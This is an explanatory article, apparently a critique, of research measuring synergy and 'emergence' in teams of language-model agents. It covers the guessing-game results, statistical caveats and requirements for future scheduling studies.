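Riedl's pairwise test uses this definition with this kind of outcome, so two independent, stubborn agents would appear to have synergy. Riedl repeated the test with minimum mutual information, and 20 percent of groups still passed, but the two stubborn agents would appear to have synergy under that definition too. A control that shifted each agent's sequence in time separately would preserve the stubbornness and show how much of the score comes from it.

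*A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information* (2012) argued that the original definition doesn't fully capture redundancy. Liardi and colleagues count at least 19 approaches to defining it since 2010 and find no consensus on the best one. No definition can have all the properties researchers want, because some of them are incompatible.

Splitting the data into only two levels makes estimates possible in short games, but a guess just above the middle and one far above it both become "high". Riedl also acknowledges that a single task can't establish how common synergy is among language models. He chose the guessing game because complementary behaviour solves it, which makes it a favourable task for finding synergy.

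### The same game with other models

The 2026 version reports results for four more models, all since superseded. The two columns on the right show pooled p-values.

| Model | Success: plain | Success: persona | Success: persona and thinking about others | Practical criterion | Pairwise synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.5% | 14% | 5.5% | 1.000 | < 0.001 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53% | 59% | 61% | 0.015 | < 0.001 |
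| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60% | 75% | 71% | 0.662 | < 0.001 |
| Qwen3 235B | 51% | 71% | 58% | 0.0002 | < 0.001 |

The pairwise measure is positive for every model, including the one that almost always fails. The practical criterion is positive for only two of the four. For Gemini, the two tests of that criterion disagree. The pooled p-value is 0.662, but the test on corrected scores gives p-values below 0.0001 for both prompts with personas.

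Success rates are a better guide to what the prompts achieved. Personas raised success for all four models, by as much as 20 percentage points for Qwen3. Adding the instruction to think about others raised it by a further 2 points for Llama 70B and lowered it for the other three. Riedl reports that Llama 8B did significantly worse with that instruction than with the plain prompt (p = 0.007). Percentages such as 5.5 imply 200 groups per prompt. With that many groups, 0.007 is the p-value for the comparison with personas, and the p-value for the comparison with the plain prompt would be about 0.10.

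The larger models did far better than agents making identical guesses could. If the targets are spread evenly, ten such agents can hit about one target in ten, close to Llama 8B's success rate. Llama 70B, Gemini and Qwen3 solved more than half of their games even with the plain prompt, so their agents' guesses must have differed in useful ways. Independent random variation may account for some of this success, and a comparison with groups of noisy binary-search agents would show how much.

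When Qwen3 was told that 8 was too low and 9 too high, it often repeated the same reasoning without settling on a guess, because no whole number lies between them. Its reasoning sometimes included the possibility that the other agents might have changed their guesses, but this didn't resolve the problem. Riedl added a line to its prompt that told it to repeat its last guess if it kept reconsidering.

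### A proposal to reserve the word "emergent"

In their position paper of October 2026, Riedl and Rosas propose a general rule that a system's behaviour is "emergent only if it carries synergistic information about task-relevant outcomes". They would apply it to the components inside a language model, to teams of agents and to people working with AI. Their rule concerns the relation between a whole and its parts, unlike the definition based on jumps in ability as models get larger.

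The proposal would make claims of emergence easier to dispute, because researchers would have to name the parts, the outcome, the time interval and the measure of redundancy, and then show synergy. Riedl and Rosas list 14 points to report, including the control data and which features of the original data they preserve. They also ask researchers to rule out shared cues as the source of synergy. This is hard to do in the guessing game because every agent receives the same feedback.

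They argue that their criterion, unlike emergence with scale, doesn't depend on how performance is scored. This is too strong, because the outcome used in the test is often the score itself. Suppose one cook makes soup and another makes salad, and each independently succeeds half the time. If a meal counts only when both dishes are ready, the two cooks' results together give 0.81 bits of information about the outcome, and each result alone gives 0.31. Using minimum mutual information to measure redundancy, the synergy is 0.5 bits. An alternative method in the paper's appendix gives 0.31 bits for the same case. If the score counts only the soup, the synergy is zero. All-or-nothing scoring can therefore create synergy between cooks who never coordinate, much as it can create a sudden jump in performance with model size.

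The criterion also cannot detect coordination in a team that always succeeds. If two cooks fill every order, the outcome never varies, so nothing can carry information about it and the synergy is zero. A study would need tasks that the team sometimes fails, or a finer outcome measure, such as how long each order took.

Whether a system with a central planner counts as emergent depends on what one treats as its parts. If the parts are the robots in MindAgent's kitchen, their commands could easily carry synergy about which orders succeed, since a good command for one robot depends on what the others are doing. The kitchen would then count as emergent even though a single model made every decision. If the parts are the decision-makers, there is only one, and Rosas and colleagues prove that their kind of emergence requires at least two. The parts could also be the components inside GPT-4, but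 only someone with access to the model's internals could measure them. Riedl and Rosas accept that their theory doesn't determine this choice and say that researchers should justify it.

For a team of schedulers, it makes more sense to choose the decision-makers. The proposed definition would then exclude MindAgent's claims, which concern emergence without task training, and researchers would need another name for such abilities.

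### What a scheduling study would need to record

For a test of this kind, a study of separate agents in a kitchen would need more data than completed orders. At every time step, it would need to record each agent's position, what it was holding, what it could see, the messages it received, the command it gave and whether the game accepted it. It should also record the state of every tool and the arrival time, deadline and completion time of every order.

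The time interval has to match how long actions take to affect the outcome. In the guessing game, Riedl compares each round with the next. In a kitchen where soup boils for 6 minutes, a cook's decision to start it early may not affect the outcome until much later. Comparing adjacent minutes would miss this effect, so the analysis should test several intervals.

The amount of data required is a bigger obstacle. Four agents with five types of command have 5⁴ = 625 possible joint commands, and a game of 60 steps can include at most 60 of them. Researchers could reduce each agent's behaviour to two levels, such as whether it is working on the most urgent order, which leaves 16 combinations, but they would still need many games with the same orders. Riedl and Rosas note that a full decomposition becomes intractable with six or more sources, so larger teams would have to be analysed in pairs or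 triplets.

Shuffling the agents' labels could reveal stable roles, such as one cook always chopping. To test whether the cooks respond to each other, researchers could pair one cook's log with another cook's log from a different game that had the same orders. These cooks would have reacted to the same orders but not to each other, so any synergy that remains in the paired logs probably comes from the orders.

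Even synergy that disappears with this control is only an observed pattern, and Riedl and Rosas warn against inferring a cause from it. An experimenter could test for a cause by blocking the messages in randomly chosen games or replacing one cook with a fixed script. If the agents' coordination matters, the synergy should fall and orders should take longer.
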